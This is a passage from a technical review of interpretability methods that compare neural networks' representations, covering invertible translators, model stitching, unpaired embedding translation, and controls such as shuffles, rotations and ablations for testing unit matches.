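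In practice, the random vector sometimes keeps its meaning when the condition changes. Ardizzone and colleagues trained a network of 24 coupling blocks on handwritten digits, with the digit's label as the condition. When they kept the random vector fixed and changed the label, the network produced different digits in the same handwriting style. They also recovered the vector from a real handwritten digit and used it to generate the other nine digits with similar thickness and slant. They point out that this wasn't guaranteed, because the network could have learned a separate code for each digit.

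Rombach and colleagues use the same idea to edit images. Given an image and its source representation, they run the translator backwards to get the residual, change the source, and run the translator forwards with the same residual. If the residual means the same thing with the new source, the new image keeps the details that the source doesn't determine.

The published code includes an extreme case that turns photographs of faces into anime drawings or oil portraits. The "source network" is only a label for the type of picture. The target network is an autoencoder trained on both types, which compresses images into vectors and reconstructs them. The training data has no matching pairs of photographs and drawings, so any resemblance between a face and its drawing depends on the residual keeping its meaning when the label changes.

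### From BERT to BigGAN

The best-known experiment connects BERT, a language model, to BigGAN, the ImageNet generator that also appears in *Rosetta Neurons*. The published code uses SBERT, a version of BERT that represents a whole sentence as one vector. The aim is to turn a sentence into a picture, although neither model learned to do this.

The translator needs training pairs that contain a sentence vector and a BigGAN latent vector. Captioned photographs wouldn't directly provide them, because BigGAN has no encoder to turn a photograph back into a latent vector. Rombach and colleagues therefore start with generated images, whose latent vectors they already know:

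1. Draw a latent vector and let BigGAN generate an image from it.
2. Use a captioning model to describe the image in a sentence.
3. Run the sentence through the language model to get the source representation.
4. Train the translator on the source representation and the original latent vector.

After training, the captioning model is no longer needed. The language model turns a user's sentence into a vector, the translator combines this vector with a random residual, and BigGAN generates the image.

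The correspondence between language and pictures comes from the captioning model, a third network whose weights the code takes from an online tutorial. If the captioning model captions every terrier as "a dog", the translator cannot learn which words go with terriers, and the breed becomes part of the residual. If it regularly labels wolves as dogs, the translator learns the same error.

The translator has 20 invertible blocks and takes less than a day to train on one GPU. Training BigGAN itself took far more computation, using up to 512 of Google's TPU chips in parallel, according to Ardizzone and colleagues. Training the translator requires only the outputs of the two frozen models, not their gradients. The code demonstrates this with a version for BigBiGAN, a related model written in a different software framework. The program exchanges ordinary arrays of numbers with the image model,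 treating it as a black box. Guided inversion couldn't treat the generator this way, because it has to calculate how each change to the latent vector affects the generator's units.

Rombach and colleagues compared the results with earlier text-to-image systems on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. They used two common scores, both of which rely on an image classifier called Inception:

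- **Inception score** is higher when the classifier assigns confident labels to individual images and a wide range of labels across the whole set.
- **Fréchet Inception distance (FID)** compares the classifier's activations on generated images with its activations on real ones. Lower is better.

| System | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 25.89 | 35.49 |
| DM-GAN | 30.49 | 32.64 |
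| BERT-to-BigGAN translator | 34.7 | 30.63 |

The translator did better than both of these systems on both scores, though another system, SD-GAN, had a slightly higher Inception score (35.69). These are good results for a day's training, but they owe much to BigGAN, which had already been trained to generate images on ImageNet, whereas the other systems were trained on COCO. The Inception classifier was also trained on ImageNet, so it probably favours images that look like ImageNet photographs.

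Neither score measures whether a picture matches its sentence. A system could ignore the text and still score well if its pictures were realistic and varied. It would fail in the same way as the one-dimensional translator $v=b$, which produces the right distribution of targets but ignores the source. One reviewer asked for *R-precision*, which tests whether the generated image can be used to pick the correct caption from a set, and still listed its absence as a concern after reading the reply from Rombach and colleagues. The paper's sample images follow their captions, but the two scores don't show how often this happens.

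### Image models as the source

The translator can also connect two image models, and then training needs no captions. Both models process the same photograph, and their activations form a training pair. Rombach and colleagues translated from image classifiers and from segmentation models, which label each region of a picture, to an autoencoder. The autoencoder's decoder turned the translated vectors into images.

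A segmentation model might label the top of a picture as sky and the bottom as water. The translator can use this to set the layout, while the residual determines the colour of the sky and the shape of the waves. With a classifier as the source, the images tend to show the same kind of object but may differ in its position or background. Because the autoencoder stays the same, only the translator needs retraining when the source changes. Researchers can see which details the source layer does not capture by sampling several residuals for one source representation.

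In another example from the code, both networks are face autoencoders, the source for 32 × 32 pixel images and the target for 256 × 256. A small image doesn't determine details such as individual hairs, so each draw of the residual gives a different sharp face that fits the same small image. A deterministic predictor would tend to average these possibilities, just as it returned $0.8a$ in the one-dimensional example.

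Researchers have since built much larger models with the same kind of objective. STARFlow has 3.8 billion parameters and generates images from text in the latent space of an existing autoencoder. Its layers compute the scale and shift for each part of the vector from all the parts before it, instead of splitting the vector in two as coupling layers do. Gu and colleagues prove that three such blocks can approximate any continuous probability density. The disadvantage is that the model must generate the parts of an image one after another, although it can run the reverse direction in parallel.

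STARFlow is an image generator built partly from existing components. It keeps the autoencoder's encoder frozen but fine-tunes the decoder to handle the added noise, so its results don't show how much a larger translator would improve translation between two unchanged networks.

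## What a successful translation shows about the networks

The translator fills in at random whatever the source network's representation leaves unspecified, so it can also reveal what that network has discarded. Rombach and colleagues used it this way to examine a segmentation model layer by layer. It is harder to say whether a successful translation shows that two networks represent the same things.

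### Reading off what a layer has discarded

The diagnosis takes four steps:

1. Run a picture through the source network and record the representation $z_\Phi$ at one layer.
2. Draw several residuals and translate each of them with the same $z_\Phi$.
3. Turn the results into pictures with the target autoencoder's decoder.
4. Compare the pictures. Whatever differs between them is something that $z_\Phi$ does not determine.

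For the segmentation model, the samples varied more at later layers. Samples for landscape photographs, for example, showed the same scene in different lighting or colours. The model computes a score for every category at every position, then labels each position with the highest-scoring category. The translator's pictures varied much less when it received the scores than when it received only the labels, which produced widely varying pictures. Rombach and colleagues conclude that the scores still contain information that segmentation doesn't need, such as an animal's colour. They judged this from the pictures and did not measure how much each property varied.

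Properties that stay the same across samples are harder to interpret, because the layer may represent them or the translator may infer them from something else. If every polar bear in the training photographs stood on snow, all the samples for a polar bear would contain snow, even if the layer had kept only information about the animal.

A property can also vary because the translator is poor. A translator that did not depend on its source, like $v=b$ in the one-dimensional example, would make everything vary even if the layer had discarded nothing. Running the sampled pictures back through the source network can test for this. If the pictures differ only in what the layer discards, their representations should be close to the original $z_\Phi$.

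The target network also limits what we can learn from a translation. The autoencoder for animal pictures compresses each picture into 128 numbers, so we can't use it to test whether a layer retains details that those numbers leave out.

### What happens without a residual

Rombach and colleagues tested whether the residual was necessary by replacing the invertible network with an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), which returns a single output for each source. They repeated the diagnosis on pictures of animals. Both translators worked well for early layers, where the source leaves little undetermined. At a deeper layer, the MLP no longer captured the variation among possible pictures. At the last layer, it returned an average of all the possible pictures, while the invertible network still produced coherent pictures of animals. FID scores over the whole test set showed the same pattern.

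As in the one-dimensional example, a deterministic prediction keeps only part of the target's variance. The share is the square of the correlation between source and target:

| Correlation between source and target | Share of the target's variance in the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.20 | 4% |

With a correlation of 0.20, the predictions barely differ from one input to the next. In an image model, this gives nearly the same blurred picture every time.

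The blur is useful because it shows how much information is missing. The invertible translator replaces the missing information with random detail, so its pictures look sharp even when the source determines very little of what they show. We therefore have to compare several samples, because we can learn almost nothing about the source from one good-looking picture.

### Realistic pictures from almost no information

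Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, measured the quality of pictures reconstructed from different layers of AlexNet, using FID (lower is better). They trained an autoencoder on the images, then trained a conditional invertible network, with the same kind of loss as the translator, to recover what each layer had discarded. They compared the results with those of an earlier method by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which reconstructs a picture directly from the representation.

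| AlexNet layer | FID, invertible network | FID, direct reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Third fully connected layer | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output | 27.4 | 352.6 |

AlexNet's output contains only class predictions, yet the invertible network's FID is just 3.8 points worse there than at the last convolutional layer. This is a success for the method, which is meant to produce natural pictures from any layer. But as in the text-to-image test, FID doesn't measure how much of the source information survived.

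### Splitting a representation into named factors

Someone comparing samples by eye has to decide what has changed. *Making Sense of CNNs* addresses this with another invertible network that splits the autoencoder's vector into factors, each tied to a concept such as smiling. If the smiling factor varies between samples, the layer doesn't determine whether the person is smiling.

This second network comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Let $z$ be the representation to interpret. The network $T$ turns it into a vector of the same length, split into groups of coordinates:

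$$T(z)=(\tilde z_0,\tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_K).$$

Groups 1 to $K$ each represent a concept, and $\tilde z_0$ holds everything else. Nobody has to label the concepts directly. Training uses pairs of images that have a concept in common, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. For a pair $a,b$ that shares concept $F$, the loss includes the term

$$\frac{\|\tilde z_F^{\,b}-\sigma\,\tilde z_F^{\,a}\|^2}{1-\sigma^2},$$

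where $\sigma$ is a chosen correlation between 0 and 1. Suppose the factor has one coordinate and $\sigma=0.9$. If the two images have values 1 and 0.9, the term is 0. If they have values 1 and −1, it is 19. Training therefore gives the two images similar values for the shared factor, while the loss treats their other factors as independent. As in the translator's loss, a determinant term stops the values from shrinking to zero.

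Because $T$ is invertible, a researcher can replace one factor and convert the result back. In an autoencoder for coloured handwritten digits, Esser and colleagues changed the digit in one picture by replacing its digit factor with another picture's. They could do the same with the colour factor. This leaves the original model unchanged, so its performance doesn't drop.

They also estimated how many coordinates each concept needs, using the correlation between the two images of a pair at each coordinate of $z$. For two models with 64 coordinates, they got:

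| Model | Digit | Colour | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Classifier that ignores colour | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The differences are in the expected direction, since shape matters more than colour for classifying digits, but the sizes are only rough. The formula assigns coordinates in proportion to $\exp(s_F)$, where $s_F$ is a concept's correlation score and "everything else" receives the highest possible score. The printed formula defines $s_F$ as a sum over coordinates. With a sum, the sizes in the table would require average correlations of about 0.98, even for colour in a classifier that doesn't use it, so Esser and colleagues presumably used the average instead.

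If an average is used, a concept with no correlation would still receive about 11 or 12 of the 64 coordinates, so the classifier's 11 colour coordinates aren't evidence that it represents colour. A small factor doesn't mean that the concept is missing either, because the autoencoder's digit factor is about as small, and swapping it changes the digit.

### Why translation alone says little about shared features

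Suppose the source network just outputs the pixels of the picture. The target representation is a function of those pixels, so a sufficiently flexible translator could compute it exactly, even though the source had learned nothing.

A source network with random weights could do well for a similar reason. Its early layers may retain most of the information in a picture, even though the network was never trained to organise it. The translator of Rombach and colleagues has 20 invertible blocks, which give it plenty of capacity to organise that information itself. They report no comparison with an untrained source network.

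This flexibility is useful for diagnosis, because a translator that can use any information in the source, however it is arranged, shows more accurately what is missing. But it also makes a successful translation poor evidence that the source and target have learned the same features. To test that, researchers need a map too simple to compute much of the target's representation itself.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

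*Model stitching* uses such a map. It takes the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and trains a small layer to connect them. Both networks stay frozen. If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the sender up to layer $\ell$, $A_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the receiver, and $s$ is the connecting layer, the *stitching penalty* is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal L\bigl(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\bigr)-\mathcal L(A),$$

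where $\mathcal L$ is the error on the receiver's task. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's costs 3 points of accuracy.

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They joined the early layers of three other networks to the later layers of AlexNet, which had an error of 43% on ImageNet by itself. The stitched networks had these errors:

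| Joined after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on photographs of places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The error was over 99% without a trained connecting layer, as we would expect from networks that store their features in different orders. With a trained connecting layer, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable, whatever the sender had been trained on. The fifth layer was more specific to the sender's task.

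*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) extended this to more kinds of training. Its connecting layer was a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position but can't move information between positions. The researchers could stitch together image classifiers trained from different random starts at every layer they tried, losing at most about 3 points of accuracy. Early layers from networks trained without labels could also replace those of a network trained with labels, lowering accuracy by up to 5 points.

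Bansal and colleagues found that a better sender can even improve the receiver. A network trained on 10,000 images did better with early layers from a network trained on 25,000. They take such results as evidence that good networks learn similar representations, and that more data leads to better versions of those representations.

Stitching has a practical advantage over measures of overall geometry. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its geometric similarity to other representations, but a stitch can give those coordinates zero weight. However, a stitch can also miss real differences if they don't affect the receiver's answers.

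### A perfect stitch between different representations

The two exclusive-or networks from the first section have no matching units, yet a linear map can stitch each into the other with no penalty. Network A outputs $a_1+a_2$ and network B outputs $b_1-2b_2$. Stitching A into B replaces B's hidden vector with $(a_1+a_2,\;0)$, so B outputs $a_1+a_2$, which is correct for every input. In the other direction, replacing A's hidden vector with $(b_1-2b_2,\;0)$ makes A output $b_1-2b_2$, which is also correct for every input.

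For the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), B computes the hidden vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1), but the stitch gives (0, 0) for both. The stitch produces vectors that B can use, but they can differ from the ones B would compute.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in trained image classifiers. They could stitch a late layer of one small residual network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suggest that the stitch produces a representation that differs from the one the receiving network normally gets but leads to similar results.

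In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit had its own background colour. They trained one network to classify by shape and another by colour, each on images where only that feature was informative. They could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

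The colour network might have carried some information about shape by accident, so another experiment removed the digits altogether. The sender was trained on plain coloured images and the receiver on grey digits. The stitch learned to map each colour to a digit. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, whereas the receiver scored 99% on its own digits.

They then replaced the sender with *clustered noise*, picking a random vector for each class and adding more random noise to produce individual examples. The table includes this experiment, with an ImageNet classifier as the receiver, and two stitches between trained networks. "Stylised" images have altered textures, so a network has to rely more on shape.

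| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Stylised-image network into ImageNet network | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

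Some stitches fail, and the failures are hard to interpret because training may have failed to find a good map that exists. The stylised-image network was also less accurate before stitching. But the successes can't mean that random noise, birdsong and photographs contain the same features.

Smith and colleagues think that stitching worked mainly because the sender's representations formed well-separated clusters. For example, suppose a sender represents red images as (1, 0) and green images as (0, 1), and the receiver classifies (2, 1) as the digit 0 and (−1, 3) as the digit 1. The linear map

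$$s=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

sends red to 0 and green to 1. The training labels determine which cluster goes where, and the map needs nothing in common between colours and digits. In line with this explanation, stitching accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters overlap more.

### Which safeguards help

The most obvious safeguard is to restrict the map. Bansal and colleagues argue that the connecting layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could turn any representation into any other. When they retrained the whole upper part of the receiver, the results for a trained sender and a random one could be indistinguishable. But Smith and colleagues used the same kind of simple layer, a 1 × 1 convolution, so that restriction isn't enough.

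An *orthogonal* map is more restrictive because it can rotate and reflect a representation but not stretch it, so it couldn't send (1, 0) to the longer vector (2, 1). Even this restriction may not make a successful translation more informative near the end of a classifier. With enough training, the classes can form tight clusters whose centres are all equally far apart, a pattern called *neural collapse*. An orthogonal map can always align two such arrangements if they have the same size and number of classes, whatever the classes are.

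Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, used an orthogonal map to align five digit classifiers that had reached neural collapse and differed only in their random seeds. The reconstruction error after alignment was about 13%, and they could still identify each network from its final layer's behavior in all 20 ordered pairs. This is a small study of simple networks, but it shows that networks with similar geometry can differ in what they compute.

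Held-out data are essential too. A linear map between two 512-unit layers has 262,144 weights and can usually fit 100 examples exactly, even if the layers are unrelated. Truong and Phan used separate images to fit the map, describe each network and test the identification. However, held-out images help only if they can reveal the difference between the networks. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, but the stitches still succeeded because colour and label were linked in the same way as in the training images. Digits on the wrong backgrounds would have shown which network relied on colour.

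Researchers can also use an untrained network as the sender. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for networks with random weights, especially at later layers, so their connecting layer wasn't just learning the task from scratch. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes using a random network to measure unwanted learning by the connecting layer. This comparison would not reveal the problem with the colour network, though. That network sorts images into tight classes and a random one doesn't, so beating the random one shows only that the sender contains something useful.

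*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training a stitch on the task with *direct matching*, which fits the sender's activations to the receiver's. Direct matching reveals the difference between the exclusive-or networks, because no map from A can explain any of the variance of $b_1$ or more than a third of the variance of $b_2$.

The two criteria can conflict in real networks as well. Lenc and Vedaldi trained maps to undo the effect that flipping an image has on AlexNet's activations. From the third convolutional layer on, the maps that reproduced the activations better led to worse classification.

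*Model Alignment Search* (2025) also objects that stitching works in only one direction and can use variation in the sender that doesn't affect the sender's own behaviour. To address the problem that Smith and colleagues raised, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tests backward as well as forward compatibility, so that the networks' invariances also count. The paper reports that this distinguishes models that rely on different cues and makes shortcuts much less of a problem.

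### Translating without matching pairs

Every method so far has relied on pairs or labels to specify what the map should match. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used neither to translate between models that turn texts into vectors. It used vectors from each model, but no text known to have been processed by both.

The method maps both models' vectors into a shared space and back out. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that this network classifies as real. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must also return roughly the original, and translation must preserve the distances between vectors.

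For the best pairs of models, translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In some tests, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake. The matching result is more convincing because in some embedding spaces even unrelated texts have fairly high cosine similarity.

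This is stronger evidence of shared structure than an ordinary translation, because the translator has no labels showing where each cluster belongs and must rely on the shapes of the two sets of vectors. But shape doesn't always determine the correct map. If the source and target values both follow a standard normal distribution, $b=a$ and $b=-a$ produce the same distribution, though one could be exactly right and the other exactly wrong. Researchers therefore still need some true pairs to test the result. The models also all learned from human text, so their common structure may come partly from similar training data.

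### Why there is still no list of matching units

A linear stitch can undo any invertible linear mixing of the sender's units. The stitching penalty therefore stays the same even if every unit responds to something different after the mixing, so a low penalty doesn't show whether the original units were special. Khosla and Williams's matching score, by contrast, fell as they rotated a layer's axes.

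A sufficiently flexible invertible translator can also undo such mixing in its source. If we rotate its target, adding the same rotation to the end of the translator keeps the loss the same. The unpaired method has the same limitation, since rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their cosine similarities or distances.

The weights of a linear stitch don't reliably show which units match. If two sender units $a_1$ and $a_2$ are exact duplicates and both match a receiver unit $b$, then $b=a_1$, $b=a_2$ and $b=\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)$ all fit equally well, so the weights could make it look as if $b$ has one partner or two. A stitch trained on the task could also use units that don't resemble $b$, as in the exclusive-or example. In the invertible translator, the effect of each source unit can change with the input and the residual, so there is no fixed table of weights to read.

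Esser and colleagues name their factors, but each factor can depend on every unit in the layer. So a classifier and an autoencoder can both have a digit factor even if neither has a single unit that represents the digit.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the connecting layer could be restricted to permutations. It would then connect each receiver unit to exactly one sender unit, producing a list of matched pairs. But like one-to-one assignment, this would require layers of equal width and would match every unit, including those with no real counterpart.

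## Testing whether a match is real

A search for mutual nearest neighbours will produce a list of matched units even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers can check the list by changing one thing at a time and repeating the comparison.

| Test | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled positions | Which activations the matching compares | Chance, given how often and how strongly each unit responds |
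| Untrained networks | The weights | Matches due to the architecture or to the number of candidates |
| Rotated basis | The axes of one layer | A shared subspace without matching units |
| Held-out inputs | The sample | Luck in picking the best of many candidates |
| Different kinds of input | The subject matter | Features that only tend to occur together |
| Intervention | The unit's activation | Units that respond alike but have different effects |

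### Shuffled positions

Suppose two units both have the activations 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 at six aligned positions. Their correlation is 1. If we reorder the second unit's values as 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, the correlation becomes −0.5. The second unit still has each value as often as before, but its 3s no longer occur at the same positions as the first unit's.

Dravid and colleagues tested whole networks by recording the activations as usual, randomly reordering the positions for one of the two models, and searching for mutual nearest neighbours at K = 1. They used three random orders at each model size. The search returned roughly 20 to 100 matches, and the number did not rise steadily with model size.

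This is far below the about 20,000 matches that independent random correlations would give for the smallest models, probably because units within a network are correlated with each other. If 1,000 units in network A tend to respond together, a chance overlap with a unit in network B raises that unit's correlation with all 1,000, but only one of them can be its nearest neighbour.

Most of these chance matches should also be weak. With $N$ independent positions, correlations between unrelated units have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.0003 for 10 million tokens. But rarely active units can correlate strongly by chance. If two units each respond equally strongly at only three positions and share one by accident, their correlation is about 0.33. With 1,000 such units in each network, we would expect about one such overlap in 10 million tokens. The shuffle doesn't change how rarely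 each unit responds, so it accounts for these accidental overlaps.

For images, shuffling single positions may make the test too easy to pass. Neighbouring positions in a picture tend to have similar activations, so the 12.8 million positions from 50,000 images are far from independent. If a unit's activation were constant across each image, there would be only 50,000 independent values, and chance correlations would be 16 times as large. Pairing one unit's activation map with the other unit's map from a different image would be stricter, because it keeps neighbouring positions together. It would also reveal units that match only because both respond more strongly at the centre of the frame, since they would still correlate after the shuffle.

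The shuffled count estimates how many chance matches to expect, but it doesn't show which matches are due to chance. If a search found 1,000 pairs and the shuffled version found 100, up to about a tenth of the original pairs could be accidental. Comparing the correlations in the two lists would help show which pairs to discard.

### Untrained networks

Untrained networks have random weights, but their units can still respond alike when given the same inputs, for example if two random filters both happen to be sensitive to brightness. Larger networks also have more candidate units, which might increase the number of matches without any learning.

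Dravid and colleagues ran their procedure on untrained language and vision models with three random seeds. They found few matches, and the number showed no systematic trend with model size. Between trained models, the number of matches grew steadily with size. The architecture and the number of candidates therefore can't explain that growth.

This test doesn't tell us why training produces matches, which could still come from shared training data.

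### Rotating one network's axes

Two networks can pass both tests even if their individual units don't correspond, because the networks may share a subspace. To check, we replace the units of one layer with random mixtures of those units and match again. If the scores stay the same, the match comes from the shared subspace rather than from individual units.

Let $f$ and $g$ be uncorrelated features with variance 1. Network A has units $a_1=f$ and $a_2=g$, and network B has the same units in the other order, $b_1=g$ and $b_2=f$. Now rotate B's activations by 45 degrees:

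$$b_1'=\frac{b_1+b_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2'=\frac{b_1-b_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotated layer still contains all the information, since $f=(b_1'-b_2')/\sqrt2$. But the best correlation for $a_1$ has fallen from 1 to 0.71, so the original match depended on B's particular axes.

In a different pair of networks, every unit might mostly follow the brightness of the picture, $c$. Each unit could equal $\sqrt{0.8}\,c+\sqrt{0.2}\,e$, where $e$ is independent noise for each unit and all the variables have variance 1. Any unit in one network then has a correlation of 0.80 with any unit in the other, which looks like a good match. But averaging B's two units cancels some of their noise, so the rotated unit $b_1'$ has a higher correlation with $a_1$ than either original unit does.

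| What the units represent | Best correlation for $a_1$ | Best after rotating B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature each | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Mostly brightness | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.04 |

The difference in the last column is called the *excess correlation*. Following Gurnee and colleagues, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* defines it for a unit $u$ as

$$\varrho(u)=\max_{v}\rho(u,v)-\max_{v'}\rho(u,v'),$$

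where $v$ ranges over the other network's units and $v'$ over their random mixtures. The study makes these mixtures by multiplying the activations by a matrix of random normal numbers. Strictly, such a matrix also stretches the space, but each new unit is still a random mixture of the old ones, which is what the baseline needs.

Random mixing has a larger effect in wider layers. If a layer had 3,072 uncorrelated units with equal variance, the best of 3,072 random mixtures would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with any given unit. Real units are correlated with each other, so this baseline will usually be higher, and researchers have to measure it.

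Many common similarity measures can't be used for this test. Khosla and Williams point out that centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so both measures give the same result for the original and rotated layers. Their soft matching score depends on the axes, so they could use it to show that units line up better than random directions.

### Do networks agree on their axes?

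Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended this work to recordings from several brain systems. They found consistent axes between individual brains and between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives. Brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images, also shared axes.

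The conference abstract reports that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons, shorter connections to later stages and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. It gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that axes agree better than chance but not any particular level of agreement.

The likely cause is the nonlinearity, since it acts on each unit separately. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching a layer of a reference network and others for differing from it, as measured by the soft matching score. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

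However, the soft matching score depends on a layer's overall geometry as well as its axes. Networks trained to lower this score could have ended up with worse features, not just differently oriented ones. A better comparison would hold the geometry fixed and change only the axes.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes an experiment closer to this. The researchers trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a random rotation to a layer, froze it, and retrained everything after it. They repeated this for each later layer in turn.

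Rotating more layers raised the error further, by about as much as giving those layers random, untrained weights. The later layers therefore could not undo the rotations, and the network depends heavily on its particular axes.

The same study also found large differences between the axes of separately trained networks, and interprets this as evidence against convergence at the level of units. This is compatible with the results of Khosla and colleagues, because two networks' axes can agree better than random axes even when most of their units have no close match.

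The important axes in a network may not correspond to single units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* presents examples in which activations line up with axes created by the activation function, and these aren't always the standard axes with one unit each. If two networks shared non-standard axes, a search over single units could miss them.

### New samples and new kinds of input

The correlation of a best match is usually a little too high, because it is the highest of many. With 100 independent inputs and 40,000 unrelated candidates, the highest correlation would be about 0.4 by chance. On 100 new inputs, the same pair would have an average correlation of zero. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing pairs on one set of inputs and reporting their correlations on another.

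A match measured over millions of positions is much less likely to be due to chance. Testing it on held-out inputs from the same source then adds little, because they contain the same associations as the originals. If every dog in the first sample is on grass, every dog in the second probably is too, so a unit for dogs and a unit for grass could match in both samples, at least where the two features share a position on the grid.

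Testing a match on a different kind of input is more informative. Dravid and colleagues matched Pythia-6.9B to an OPT model on text from the Pile and found a matched unit in Pythia that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then tested that unit on a new dataset.

They ran the unit on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in several programming languages, and selected the functions that activated it most until they had 16 million tokens. They did the same with an unmatched Pythia unit that also responded to JavaScript. They scored each selection using F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that were selected. They then trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower values mean better predictions.

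| Method of selection | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched JavaScript unit | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched JavaScript unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched unit identified JavaScript almost perfectly. The unmatched one did only slightly better than random selection, and its selections included PHP code. This is good evidence that the matched unit's apparent meaning holds beyond the data used to find it, although the Pile also contains code and the experiment compares only one unit of each kind.

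It is weaker evidence about the match itself, because only the Pythia unit was tested. Running the matched OPT unit on the same functions would show whether the two still respond alike to code that resembles JavaScript but isn't, where they are most likely to differ.

### A tongue that isn't there

One concept in the Briard dictionary in *Rosetta Neurons* seems to be a dog's tongue. In one picture, no tongue is visible, yet the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 both respond where the tongue would normally be. The paper suggests this happens because tongues tend to occur in a particular context.

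Context can produce a high correlation between units that detect different things. Suppose one unit responds to the mouth region of a dog and another only to a visible tongue. One position in 100 is in a mouth region, both units are either fully on or off, and a tongue is visible in some share of those positions. Their correlation then depends on how many of the dogs have their tongues out:

| Share of mouth positions with a visible tongue | Correlation |
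|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.31 |

The two units never change. A photographer who likes panting dogs could make them look like an excellent match.

The published example may show a different problem, however. Both units responded when the tongue was missing, so they may be a real match for "the place below a dog's nose" that was mislabeled as a match for tongues. Both models were trained on ImageNet, so they could have learned to rely on the same context.

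To tell these cases apart, we need pictures that separate the tongue from its surroundings. Here is how three possible detectors would respond:

| Picture | Tongue detector | Mouth-region detector | Pink-object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with its tongue out | High | High | High |
| Dog with its mouth closed | Low | High | Low |
| Tongue pasted onto grass | High | Low | High |
| Dog holding a pink ball | Low | High | High |

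If both units' responses fit the same column, the match holds and we can label it more accurately. If they fit different columns, the correlation came from the context. More ordinary dog photographs wouldn't help much, because the tongue would nearly always appear in its usual place.

The generator could supply some of these pictures. In one of the paper's edits, the researchers added a tongue to a dog. Pictures of the same dog with and without a tongue would help test the partner unit in the discriminative model. But such an edit can change other parts of the picture too, so someone would have to check that the tongue is the only important difference.

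### Equal activations, different effects

Two units can do different jobs even if their activations correlate perfectly on every possible input. Their activations depend on their incoming connections, but their effects also depend on how later layers use those activations.

For example, let network A compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad y=3h_1-h_2.$$

Network B has the same two units and a third, $h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, but its output is $y=3h_3-h_2$. Both networks give 3 for the input $(1,-1)$, and the two $h_1$ units have a correlation of 1. If we set $h_1$ to zero in each network, A's output drops to 0, while B's stays at 3 because its output doesn't depend on $h_1$.

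Setting a unit to zero, or to some other fixed value, is called *ablation*. A direct test of a matched pair would go as follows:

1. Ablate the unit in network A and record how the output changes for each input.
2. Ablate its partner in network B and record the changes for the same inputs.
3. Correlate the two sets of changes.
4. Repeat this with unmatched units from the same layers that have similar average activations.

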